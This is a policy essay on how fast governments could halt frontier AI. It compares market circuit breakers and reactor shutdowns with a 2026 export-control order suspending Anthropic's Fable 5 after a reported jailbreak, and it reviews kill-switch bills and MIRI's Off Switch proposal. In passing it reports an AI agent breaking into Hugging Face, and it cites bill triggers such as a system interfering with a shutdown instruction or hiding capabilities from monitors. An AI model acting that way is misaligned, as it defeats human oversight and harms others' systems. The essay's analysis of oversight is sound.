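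Other evidence is mixed. In 1997, the President's Working Group's staff found no clear magnet effect before the first halt. Before the second, the average S&P 500 share was falling ten times as fast as it had that morning, but the staff would not draw a firm conclusion from one event. For 2020, the MWCB Working Group argued that the triggers had no pull, since the market fell past 7 per cent after each halt, with losses of up to 12.18 per cent, but never reached the next trigger at 13. This is better evidence about the 13 per cent trigger than about the first one, which the index hit within six minutes of the opening on three of the four days. A better test comes from a study abstract published by John Lothian News, which reports that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts rather than rushing to trade. Researchers disagree about China as well,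 although *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts there increased price swings instead of steadying them.

Abolishing circuit breakers wouldn't necessarily stop traders from rushing to sell before a halt, because they can do so when they merely suspect one is coming. On 19 October 1987 there was no circuit breaker, but the SEC's chairman, David Ruder, told reporters that he might want to discuss a very temporary halt. Some people blamed his remark for further selling that afternoon. With a published trigger, traders at least know how far away a halt is.

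A better trigger might depend on something other than the price level. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, suggests stopping trade when prices swing too violently, which weakens the pull in its model. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Hui Chen, the lead researcher on the main study, wants regulators to look for direct signs that the market has stopped working. Chen saw no obvious signs of that in March 2020, and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. But a computer can confirm a 7 per cent fall within a second, and everyone can agree that it happened. Having officials judge whether a market is disorderly would bring back some of the decision delay that the trigger was meant to remove.

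### Stopping a nuclear reactor

Nuclear reactors have perhaps the fastest emergency stop of any dangerous machine. In a reactor, uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, and pushing them into the core ends this chain reaction within seconds. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, earthquake sensors triggered this automatically on 11 March 2011, and all three running reactors shut down as designed.

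The fuel stayed hot, however. When uranium atoms split they leave radioactive fragments, which go on breaking down and releasing heat whatever the rods do. A standard approximation gives this decay heat as a fraction of the reactor's full power, *t* seconds after the shutdown of a reactor that had run for *T* seconds:

0.066 × (*t*^−0.2 − (*t* + *T*)^−0.2)

A reactor that has run for a year still produces heat at about 6 per cent of full power one second after shutdown, 1 per cent after an hour and half a per cent after a day. The smallest of the three reactors produced about 1,380 megawatts of heat at full power, so after an hour it was still producing about 15 megawatts. That is enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour, which somebody has to keep replacing.

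The earthquake had cut the plant off from the electricity grid, but its diesel generators started and ran the cooling systems. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high came over the sea wall and flooded most of the generators, along with much of the wiring that carried their power. Over the next three days, the fuel in all three reactors melted and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

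Fukushima Daini, a second plant about 12 kilometres to the south, also shut down its four reactors immediately, but the tsunami knocked out normal cooling for three of them. One outside power line survived, and about 200 workers hauled some nine kilometres of heavy cable into place by hand in about a day. None of the four reactors melted down. The shutdown worked equally well at both plants, and the difference in outcome came from luck, surviving equipment and workers who knew the site.

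Fukushima is stronger evidence for the preparation view than the stock market. Building the stop was not enough, because decay heat remained dangerous after the reactors shut down and only working pumps could remove it. The shutdown still helped. At full power, the reactors would have been making roughly a hundred times as much heat as they were an hour after the stop, and without cooling they would have melted much sooner. Most stops also have no equivalent of decay heat. An aircraft on the ground, for example, needs very little attention to stay safe.

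A badly built emergency stop can cause an accident. On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, pressed a shutdown button that worked in nearly all conditions, but not in the conditions the reactor was in. The control rods had graphite tips, which at first increased the reaction at the bottom of the core as the rods went in. Power surged, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

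### Stops that nobody prepared

People who think stops are fast by nature can answer that reactors and share trading are unusual because conditions in both can change within seconds. Most emergencies leave time to think, and some orders to stop have worked quickly without preparation. On the morning of 31 July 1914, as war broke out in Europe, the governors of the New York Stock Exchange decided not to open. They had no circuit breaker and no computers, and the exchange stayed shut for more than four months.

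Franklin Roosevelt gave a broader order on 6 March 1933, two days after he became president, closing every bank in the United States to stop panicked withdrawals. He relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 wartime law. His authority was doubtful enough that Congress approved the closure afterwards, but the banks had already shut. Lockdowns in 2020 also took effect quickly in many countries that had never planned for them.

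General powers can be used in many emergencies. *2020 hindsight* (2020), an article by the law firm Sidley, explains that American law lets the SEC suspend all trading for up to 90 days unless the president objects, and that other financial regulators also have emergency powers. In September 2008 the SEC used its emergency powers to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share's price will fall, in 799 financial companies. The order took effect immediately.

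In judging how fast an emergency order was, it seems fairer to count only the preparation that nobody would have done except for that kind of emergency. Roosevelt's order to close the banks relied on a legal system, a telegraph network and a public that knew who the president was, all of which took centuries to build. But these would have existed without any banking crisis, and counting all the work behind them would make every human action slow. By this standard, Roosevelt's closure needed almost no preparation, while the trading halts of March 2020 needed three decades of rule changes and regular tests.

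Stops made without preparation seem to cause problems later. Roosevelt could close the banks overnight, but nobody had a reliable list of the sound ones. Officials had only days to sort them before the first reopened on 13 March, and thousands stayed shut. The results were worse in Hong Kong in October 1987. The day after New York's crash, the city's stock exchange decided on its own, without a plan, to close for the rest of the week. When it reopened the following Monday, its main index fell by a third, and the city's futures market needed a rescue because many traders could not pay what they owed.

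## The case that AI can be stopped within hours

People who expect a quick halt to AI point out that the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models on servers they own or rent. To stop such a model, a company only has to refuse its customers' requests, since customers have no copies of the weights. A government therefore has to persuade or compel only a handful of companies, whereas Sliney's order to land had to reach thousands of crews.

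The main evidence for this view comes from June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to restrict its two newest models. Anthropic switched them off worldwide that evening.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which the company considers better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations and block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack.

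On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, or way past Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

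Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic took a little over four and a half hours to comply, slightly longer than the longest estimate for clearing American airspace in 2001.

| Date in June and July 2026 (Eastern Time) | Event |
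|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon warns officials about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, on the company's side of the story |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
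| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Sources disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Someone close to the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Another official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to ...", a remark repeated in Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* (2026).

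Both accounts could be partly true. Ninety minutes from 1 p.m. is 2:30, almost three hours before the letter came, so this was apparently a deadline for withdrawing the models voluntarily, and Anthropic let it pass. The Atlantic Council describes the 90 minutes as time to comply with the order itself, but Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. It is still unclear what officials asked for before 1 p.m. and how much they explained. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick similar questions on 18 June in *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

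On any of these accounts the decision was quick. Less than a day passed between Amazon's warning and Lutnick's letter.

### A letter in place of a rule

Lutnick could act so quickly because he used export control law, which the government normally applies to physical goods such as advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, regulates what companies may send abroad. Its rules also cover "deemed exports", in which someone releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States.

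An American agency that wants a new regulation must usually publish a draft and consider the public's comments, which can take months. Existing regulations let BIS avoid this by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence from then on. Only the company that receives the letter has to obey it. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

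The letter also needed few approvals inside the government, which Pressman and Wildavsky would have counted as clearances. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but don't have to sign off on "is informed" letters, according to S&P Global (2026). Like Roosevelt when he closed the banks, Lutnick relied on a law that Congress had passed for another purpose.

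Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the order had a plausible legal basis but doubts that the law covers everything Lutnick needed it to cover. Model weights fit the law best because they are technology that someone could send abroad. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, including some the company might need to fix the flaw.

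The law might also cover dangerous information in a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack. In that case the government could justify cutting off every foreigner only if Anthropic's filters were letting such answers through, which Anthropic denied. On the broadest reading, any use of the model by a foreigner is an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and Rozenshtein points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

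Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but his order covered foreigners of every nationality. BIS has also said that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as a release of it, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

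The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The essay's answer is that the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though people can also work backwards from the program to its source code, with difficulty.

No court has settled whether using a model is an export. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. In November BIS issued a rule on remote access, but BIS (2026) describes it as covering advanced chips and servers, so it doesn't seem to settle the question either. Anthropic had shut both models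 down within hours under an order that may have exceeded the law. A company that refused to comply until a judge ruled would have made the shutdown much slower, but it would also have risked prosecution.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission has a clearer power to stop a model, but it has not yet shown how quickly it can use that power. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, applies to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

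On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

The Commission does not appear to have used this power by early December 2026, though it has sent companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates them to 29 August. One set covered safety and security, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered their training data. Mondaq describes these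 requests as a preliminary step. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. A company would probably get more notice and a clearer reason than Anthropic did, but those steps could take far longer than a single afternoon.

### Two accounts of the danger

Officials and Anthropic disagree about what Amazon found. David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats because none passed the bar Mythos had set. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation, not a phone call.

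Anthropic says the jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. As a safety margin, the company had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it thinks Amazon's technique got only as far as that margin. When it gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the attack code.

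Anthropic was defending its own product, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Krikorian writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that more than 80 security specialists called the shutdown reckless. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, later judged Fable 5's original safeguards extraordinarily strong.

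Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix the flaw, while Anthropic says it was shown only a narrow jailbreak that also worked on other models. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 because it considered the flaw trivial, though Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues that they cannot be. A person familiar with the government's thinking gave Axios a similar explanation, complaining that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated.

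On the public evidence, Amazon's report looks like a weak reason for an emergency order. The government disclosed no specific threat when it issued the order, but the government's own evaluation might contain something worse. Anthropic's tests also cover only this one technique. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of a model's dangerous abilities.

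Officials who feared that this had already happened could reasonably stop the model and check afterwards, as Sliney did with the planes in 2001. Anthropic replies that every company's safeguards have narrow gaps, so applying the same standard to all companies would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Restoring the models took much longer than switching them off. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the first weekend. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved users. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

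In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. It promised the government earlier access to future models and quick warnings of serious jailbreaks. Lutnick's conditions included reporting malicious activity and coordinating with officials on future models, according to the Atlantic Council. The stop took hours to carry out, but ending it involved training the classifier and negotiating privately with the government.

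### Complaints about the order

The Atlantic Council argues that export controls were a poor way to stop Mythos. They are meant to prevent defined uses, such as developing a weapon, but Lutnick used them to take a working service away from every foreigner at once. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that foreign governments lost access to Mythos while using it to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Anthropic widened the order's effect by also cutting off Americans. It had little choice because it was not already checking users' nationality, so a narrower stop would have needed more preparation.

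If we count only preparation made for that kind of emergency, the shutdown needed almost none. Anthropic could already refuse its customers' requests, and BIS already had the power to send letters. But there was no published standard for when to use these powers. Krikorian complains that there was no threshold, no written reason and no way to contest the order. The four House members asked Lutnick whether the department had measured other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

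The Atlantic Council wants public criteria for such orders and a written finding of broad, continuing harm before officials can issue one. Officials would have to send the finding to Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless they had new evidence. Writing the finding would lengthen the decision delay. The other steps would add little, since officials could agree on the criteria long before and do the rest after the model was off.

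Companies may also now tell the government less. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company had notified officials of Fable 5's release several times, and they raised no objection. Government testers had also examined its safeguards before the release. If a company thinks it could lose a product for 19 days by reporting a weakness, it has a reason to keep quiet or test less thoroughly. The Atlantic Council suggests that a company's voluntary disclosures should not determine whether its models face review.

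The order may also push companies to share more with the government. Kessler said companies now know that BIS has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't voluntarily show it to the government before release. DW reported that OpenAI also received a request to limit the first users of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic has promised to share more since the order, but the government had just switched off its best product, so the promise is weak evidence of what companies will share without pressure.

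### What the order left running

Lutnick's order withdrew finished models from use but did not halt any training runs. Anthropic kept the weights, continued to sell its older models and remained free to train new ones. In the terms Barnett and colleagues use for halting AI, the government restricted inference for two models at one company. Competitors could keep selling similar models, and in the same period two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, published models whose weights anyone could download.

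The case does support the narrower claim that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn within hours when the company is in that government's country and would rather comply than fight. Such a withdrawal is also easy to check, because customers notice that the model has stopped responding. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a company had stopped a training run inside its own data centres.

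### When more people depend on the models

Stopping Fable 5 caused fairly little disruption because it had been on sale for only three days. Most customers could go back to the model they had used the week before, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Even so, Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion LegalTech claimed each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive. A company suing for access has reason to exaggerate, but the complaint suggests that a business can quickly build its plans around a new model.

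The argument from dependence is that a similar shutdown would be far more disruptive in a few years. A hospital that adopted a model last week still has the staff and procedures it used before. After three years, it may have reassigned the staff and dropped the procedures, leaving nobody there who could provide the service if the model were withdrawn. The House members' letter says that businesses and public agencies already rely on frontier models in healthcare and critical infrastructure. If that reliance grows, officials will probably hesitate longer before ordering a stop and exempt more users when they do.

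Some proposals already reflect that caution. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) argues that the United States should normally give allies notice before cutting them off, and that AI systems they need for essential public services should keep running even in an emergency. Those protections seem sensible for a hospital in Madrid, but they would also make the next order slower and leave some AI systems running.

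Customers abroad can also turn to other suppliers. European officials want to ensure that nobody has a "kill switch" over Europe's critical systems, and American cloud companies are selling services designed to make a cutoff slower. Microsoft has promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to stop serving them. Chavez notes that a sanctions order would still override such contracts, but each of these arrangements adds work between an official's signature and the shutdown.

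The disruption a stop causes also depends on how many models it covers. If officials withdraw one model and several others do the same job, even a hospital that has used it for years may be able to switch within days or weeks. The hospital would have no equivalent model to switch to if officials withdrew every frontier model at once, which is closer to what most people mean by halting AI.

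## The case that the means to stop AI must be built first

People who think the means to halt AI must be built first can accept that the order against Fable 5 took effect within hours. They can reply that Lutnick had an easy target, since the order covered two models from a single American company that chose to obey. To halt frontier AI as a whole, officials would need legal power over training runs as well as products, and a way to find out who is conducting those runs. They would also need an agreement with other governments, whose companies could otherwise carry on. Officials can't create these things in the first hours of an emergency. On this view, a halt will be as fast as a stop order only after a lot of preparation, most of which hasn't happened.

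### The Off Switch

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher make this case in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a May 2025 research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. The Off Switch, their proposed infrastructure for stopping AI on demand, would allow a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier models. The moratorium would last until researchers had good reason to think that work could resume without catastrophe, which might take decades.

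Barnett and Scher expect companies to build AI systems that far outperform people, perhaps in the 2020s or 2030s, while nobody understands how the systems work or can reliably control them. They think the likely result is human extinction, so they want a Halt eventually. They accept that governments don't yet agree, and first ask only that governments be able to stop AI if they ever decide to, which they write "should be uncontroversial".

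The reason to start early is that the means to stop AI take time to build. Suppose the Off Switch takes three years to build and something persuades governments to halt AI four years from now. If they start building today, they can stop AI soon after they decide to. If they wait until they agree to halt, companies get another three years of development after governments have recognised the danger.

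The proposal is also meant to appeal to people who don't worry about AI escaping human control. Barnett and Scher argue that the ability to monitor frontier AI and enforce limits on it would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. Someone who finds rogue AI implausible may still want a government to be able to stop a company from releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons.

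A sceptic could treat the Off Switch as insurance. If *p* is the probability that the world will need to halt AI, *L* the loss that the ability to halt it would prevent, and *C* the cost of building the switch, then the switch is worth building when *pL* is greater than *C*. With *p* at 1 per cent and *L* at $10 trillion, it would be worth up to $100 billion.

But this leaves out the harm somebody could do with the switch. If *q* is the probability of serious misuse and *M* the harm it would cause, *pL* has to exceed *C* + *qM* for the switch to be worth building. Someone who is relaxed about AI but afraid of governments will put *p* low and *q* high, and could reasonably refuse to build it. Barnett and Scher don't dismiss that worry. They compare four scenarios for the future of AI, and rate the one with an Off Switch and a Halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium-risk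 for harmful "lock-in", such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

Preparing to halt AI might also speed up its development. Shareholders sell faster when they expect trading to stop, and AI companies could similarly rush to finish their largest training runs before a halt became possible. This is speculation, but it is a reason to doubt that the ability to halt AI would have no effect until someone used it.

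The Off Switch was far from existing when Barnett and Scher wrote. Their agenda lists about 400 research questions, including which features an effective Off Switch needs and how governments could check that companies weren't secretly using their chips during a halt.

### Two bills on one day

Members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills on 23 July 2026 that would build parts of an AI off switch, but only for the United States. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

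The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, covers frontier AI generally and includes a section on emergency orders. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a shorter House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, covers only shutting systems down.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
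| What the order can stop | Development, deployment and internal use | Running a model and giving users access to it |
| What must happen first | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one | An incident |
| How long the order lasts | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit |
| Highest fine for defying it | $10 million a day, with prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day |
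| Must companies keep the ability to shut down? | No explicit duty | Yes, under a rule due within 90 days |

Both secretaries would have to consult other officials before acting, but neither would need their agreement. The homeland security secretary would act through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The commerce secretary would consult a new under secretary for AI security.

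#### Training

Only the FRONTIER Act clearly covers training. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's "development" of a frontier model, which the bill defines as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later reinforcement learning. An order would also normally cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid it by slightly changing the model.

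Even here the definition may leave a gap, because it covers only a model that "was trained" with that much computing and that somebody has made available or used in commerce. A company halfway through its first very large run could argue that it doesn't have a frontier model yet. The bill's sponsors presumably don't intend this, since the bill also defines a frontier developer as anyone who has "initiated" such training, but a company's lawyers would probably make the argument.

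The AI Kill Switch Act lists four actions that the homeland security secretary could order: stopping a system from running, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts or kinds of use, and shutting the system down. Stopping training isn't among them. An order to stop a model from running might interrupt its reinforcement learning, because the model has to run to attempt training tasks. But it would not obviously stop the first and largest stage of training a new model.

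The AI Kill Switch Act also applies only to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue in the previous year, and only to systems whose training would have cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. It would not cover a well-funded company that was training its first model and had no customers.

#### The trigger

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act before anything had gone wrong. The act requires a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The risk must come from the model helping someone make or release a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evading control.

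Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". This requirement would have been a problem for Lutnick in June, because Anthropic's tests suggested that other companies' models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets a lower bar, but it requires an incident to have happened already. Ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage would be enough, and so would some events that harm nobody, such as a system interfering with an instruction to shut it down or hiding a capability from the people monitoring it. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* says the power applies when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, which makes it sound narrower than it is. The secretary could still act in time if one of the events that harm nobody came before a disaster, but otherwise could only limit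 what follows.

The bill also requires that incidents occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach happened during an internal evaluation, and according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it involved a model that OpenAI had not released. It is therefore unclear whether the bill would have covered the breach, even though the breach drew so much attention to it. The government could argue that an attack on another company's computers is outside any test, whatever OpenAI was trying to measure.

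#### Duration and end

An order under the FRONTIER Act would begin as a provisional one, which the secretary could issue before completing a formal finding. The secretary would normally have to warn the company and let it fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too close. If the company received the order on 1 March, it would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April.

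If both sides used all their time, the secretary would have only five days to issue a final order. That order would lapse on 14 July unless the secretary made a new finding, so one emergency could keep a model switched off for 135 days before anyone had to justify the stop again. If the secretary missed the April deadline, the company could restart the model, and a second provisional order would require materially different facts.

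Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. By contrast, the AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit on a stop and no conditions for ending it. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and five days of silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

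#### Penalties

A fine of $20 million a day would be crushing for a company at the revenue threshold of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that took in $50 billion a year would earn about $137 million a day and could pay the fine with 15 per cent of its revenue. The criminal penalties in the FRONTIER Act may therefore deter more than either bill's fines. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed others to break it, could go to prison for up to ten years.

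#### A tested ability to shut down

The AI Kill Switch Act would require the government to write a rule making companies keep the technical means to carry out the Act's four actions. After an order, the government would check by audit, inspection or other means that the company had stopped. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish how they respond to serious safety incidents, and licensed outside experts would assess the very largest companies' plans, but it would not explicitly require companies to keep the means to stop.

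Neither bill explicitly requires anyone to practise a shutdown, though a proposed UK amendment on shutting down data centres does cover drills. Rehearsals of the stock market's circuit breaker exposed unnoticed faults, and an AI company could easily have a similar problem, such as an automatic system that restarts whatever an engineer switches off.

### How soon after passage?

In theory, the homeland security secretary could order a stop on the day the AI Kill Switch Act became law. The emergency power has no separate start date and doesn't depend on a rule, and the bill itself defines the companies and systems it covers. But the companies' duty to be able to carry out such an order would take effect later.

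| Days after signature | Date, if the president signed on 1 January 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 January | The secretary can order a stop after an incident |
| 90 | 1 April | Deadline for the rule requiring companies to be able to shut down |
| 120 | 1 May | The rule takes effect, if the department publishes it on the deadline |
| 180 | 30 June | Deadline for voluntary standards on how to shut systems down |

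The third row is there because American agencies normally have to publish a rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. Companies would also have 30 days to correct minor violations and technical defects after discovering them. Companies would have to be able to shut a system down about two months before the standards on how to do it arrived.

These dates assume the department would meet its deadlines. Ninety days is very little time to draft a rule, take comments and publish a final version. Realistically, the legal power would exist immediately, but the ability it relies on would come at least four months later.

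How much the gap matters depends on what the order requires. Anthropic cut off its customers in under five hours with no such rule in place, and other companies that run models on their own servers could probably do the same. Shutting down thousands of agents working inside a company's own systems might be much harder without preparation.

The government could also be slow to learn of an incident, because the bill would give a company 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. The secretary could act sooner on information from elsewhere, but if the company's report was the first news, the 15 days would probably be the longest part of the response.

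A stop under the FRONTIER Act could also come on the first day, if the commerce secretary had already appointed the new under secretary, whom the secretary must consult. The warning system would take longer to set up. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), outside experts who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. But the government would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing those experts, who would then have to obtain licences and find clients.

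### Who should hold the switch

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch but let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

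Paul worried that such an open-ended requirement could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that analyse prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause more delay. The two House bills largely avoid the problem Paul raised by covering only very large models, and the AI Kill Switch Act also has its revenue threshold.

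There are good reasons to let the company decide when to stop a model, since its engineers usually see trouble first and can act without waiting for an official order. But a company that stops its best model loses money and perhaps customers to a rival, while much of the harm from keeping it running may fall on other people. Both sides can cite the Fable 5 dispute, in which Anthropic declined to withdraw the model voluntarily and officials then forced it to on contested evidence.

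Lieu's bill would let the government stop a model and leave the company able to do so too. Suppose that each would stop a model in 80 per cent of real emergencies and 5 per cent of false alarms. If they judge independently, at least one of them would stop the model in 96 per cent of real emergencies, but also in nearly 10 per cent of false alarms. In practice they would share much of their evidence and make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Whether it is worth the extra false alarms depends on how bad the emergencies are, which is roughly what the two sides disagree about.

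Lieu wants the government involved because it needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. Moran, his Republican co-sponsor, says that AI should keep advancing and that people have a duty to keep control of the technology they build. In *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, he also suggests that the bill would help innovation. A backer makes the same argument in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), saying that brakes are the reason cars go fast.

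#### Fear of arbitrary use

The comparison with brakes is less reassuring if someone else controls the brakes. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. A coding assistant that deleted a customer's files to clear an error message might qualify. The secretary's action would have to be proportionate, and Congress would receive a report, but a hostile official could probably find a qualifying incident at any large AI company.

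The FRONTIER Act has a stricter trigger, and the secretary would have to prove the case at the hearing. But the secretary would also choose the hearing officer, and no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. An official acting in bad faith could keep a product off the market for up to 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence.

The best reply is that the government already has some power to stop AI, as the Fable 5 order showed, and that a statute would limit how officials use it. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would also give companies a hearing and stated conditions for lifting an order, neither of which Anthropic had in June. An official might still get around the bill by citing a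 different reason, such as ordinary export control, so the protection would depend on how strictly courts read the word "ground".

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that shutting down a model could interrupt the work of companies that use it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rule. It would also have to consider whether to require milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving users to an earlier version, but it would not have to adopt any of them.

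#### A switch may not be enough

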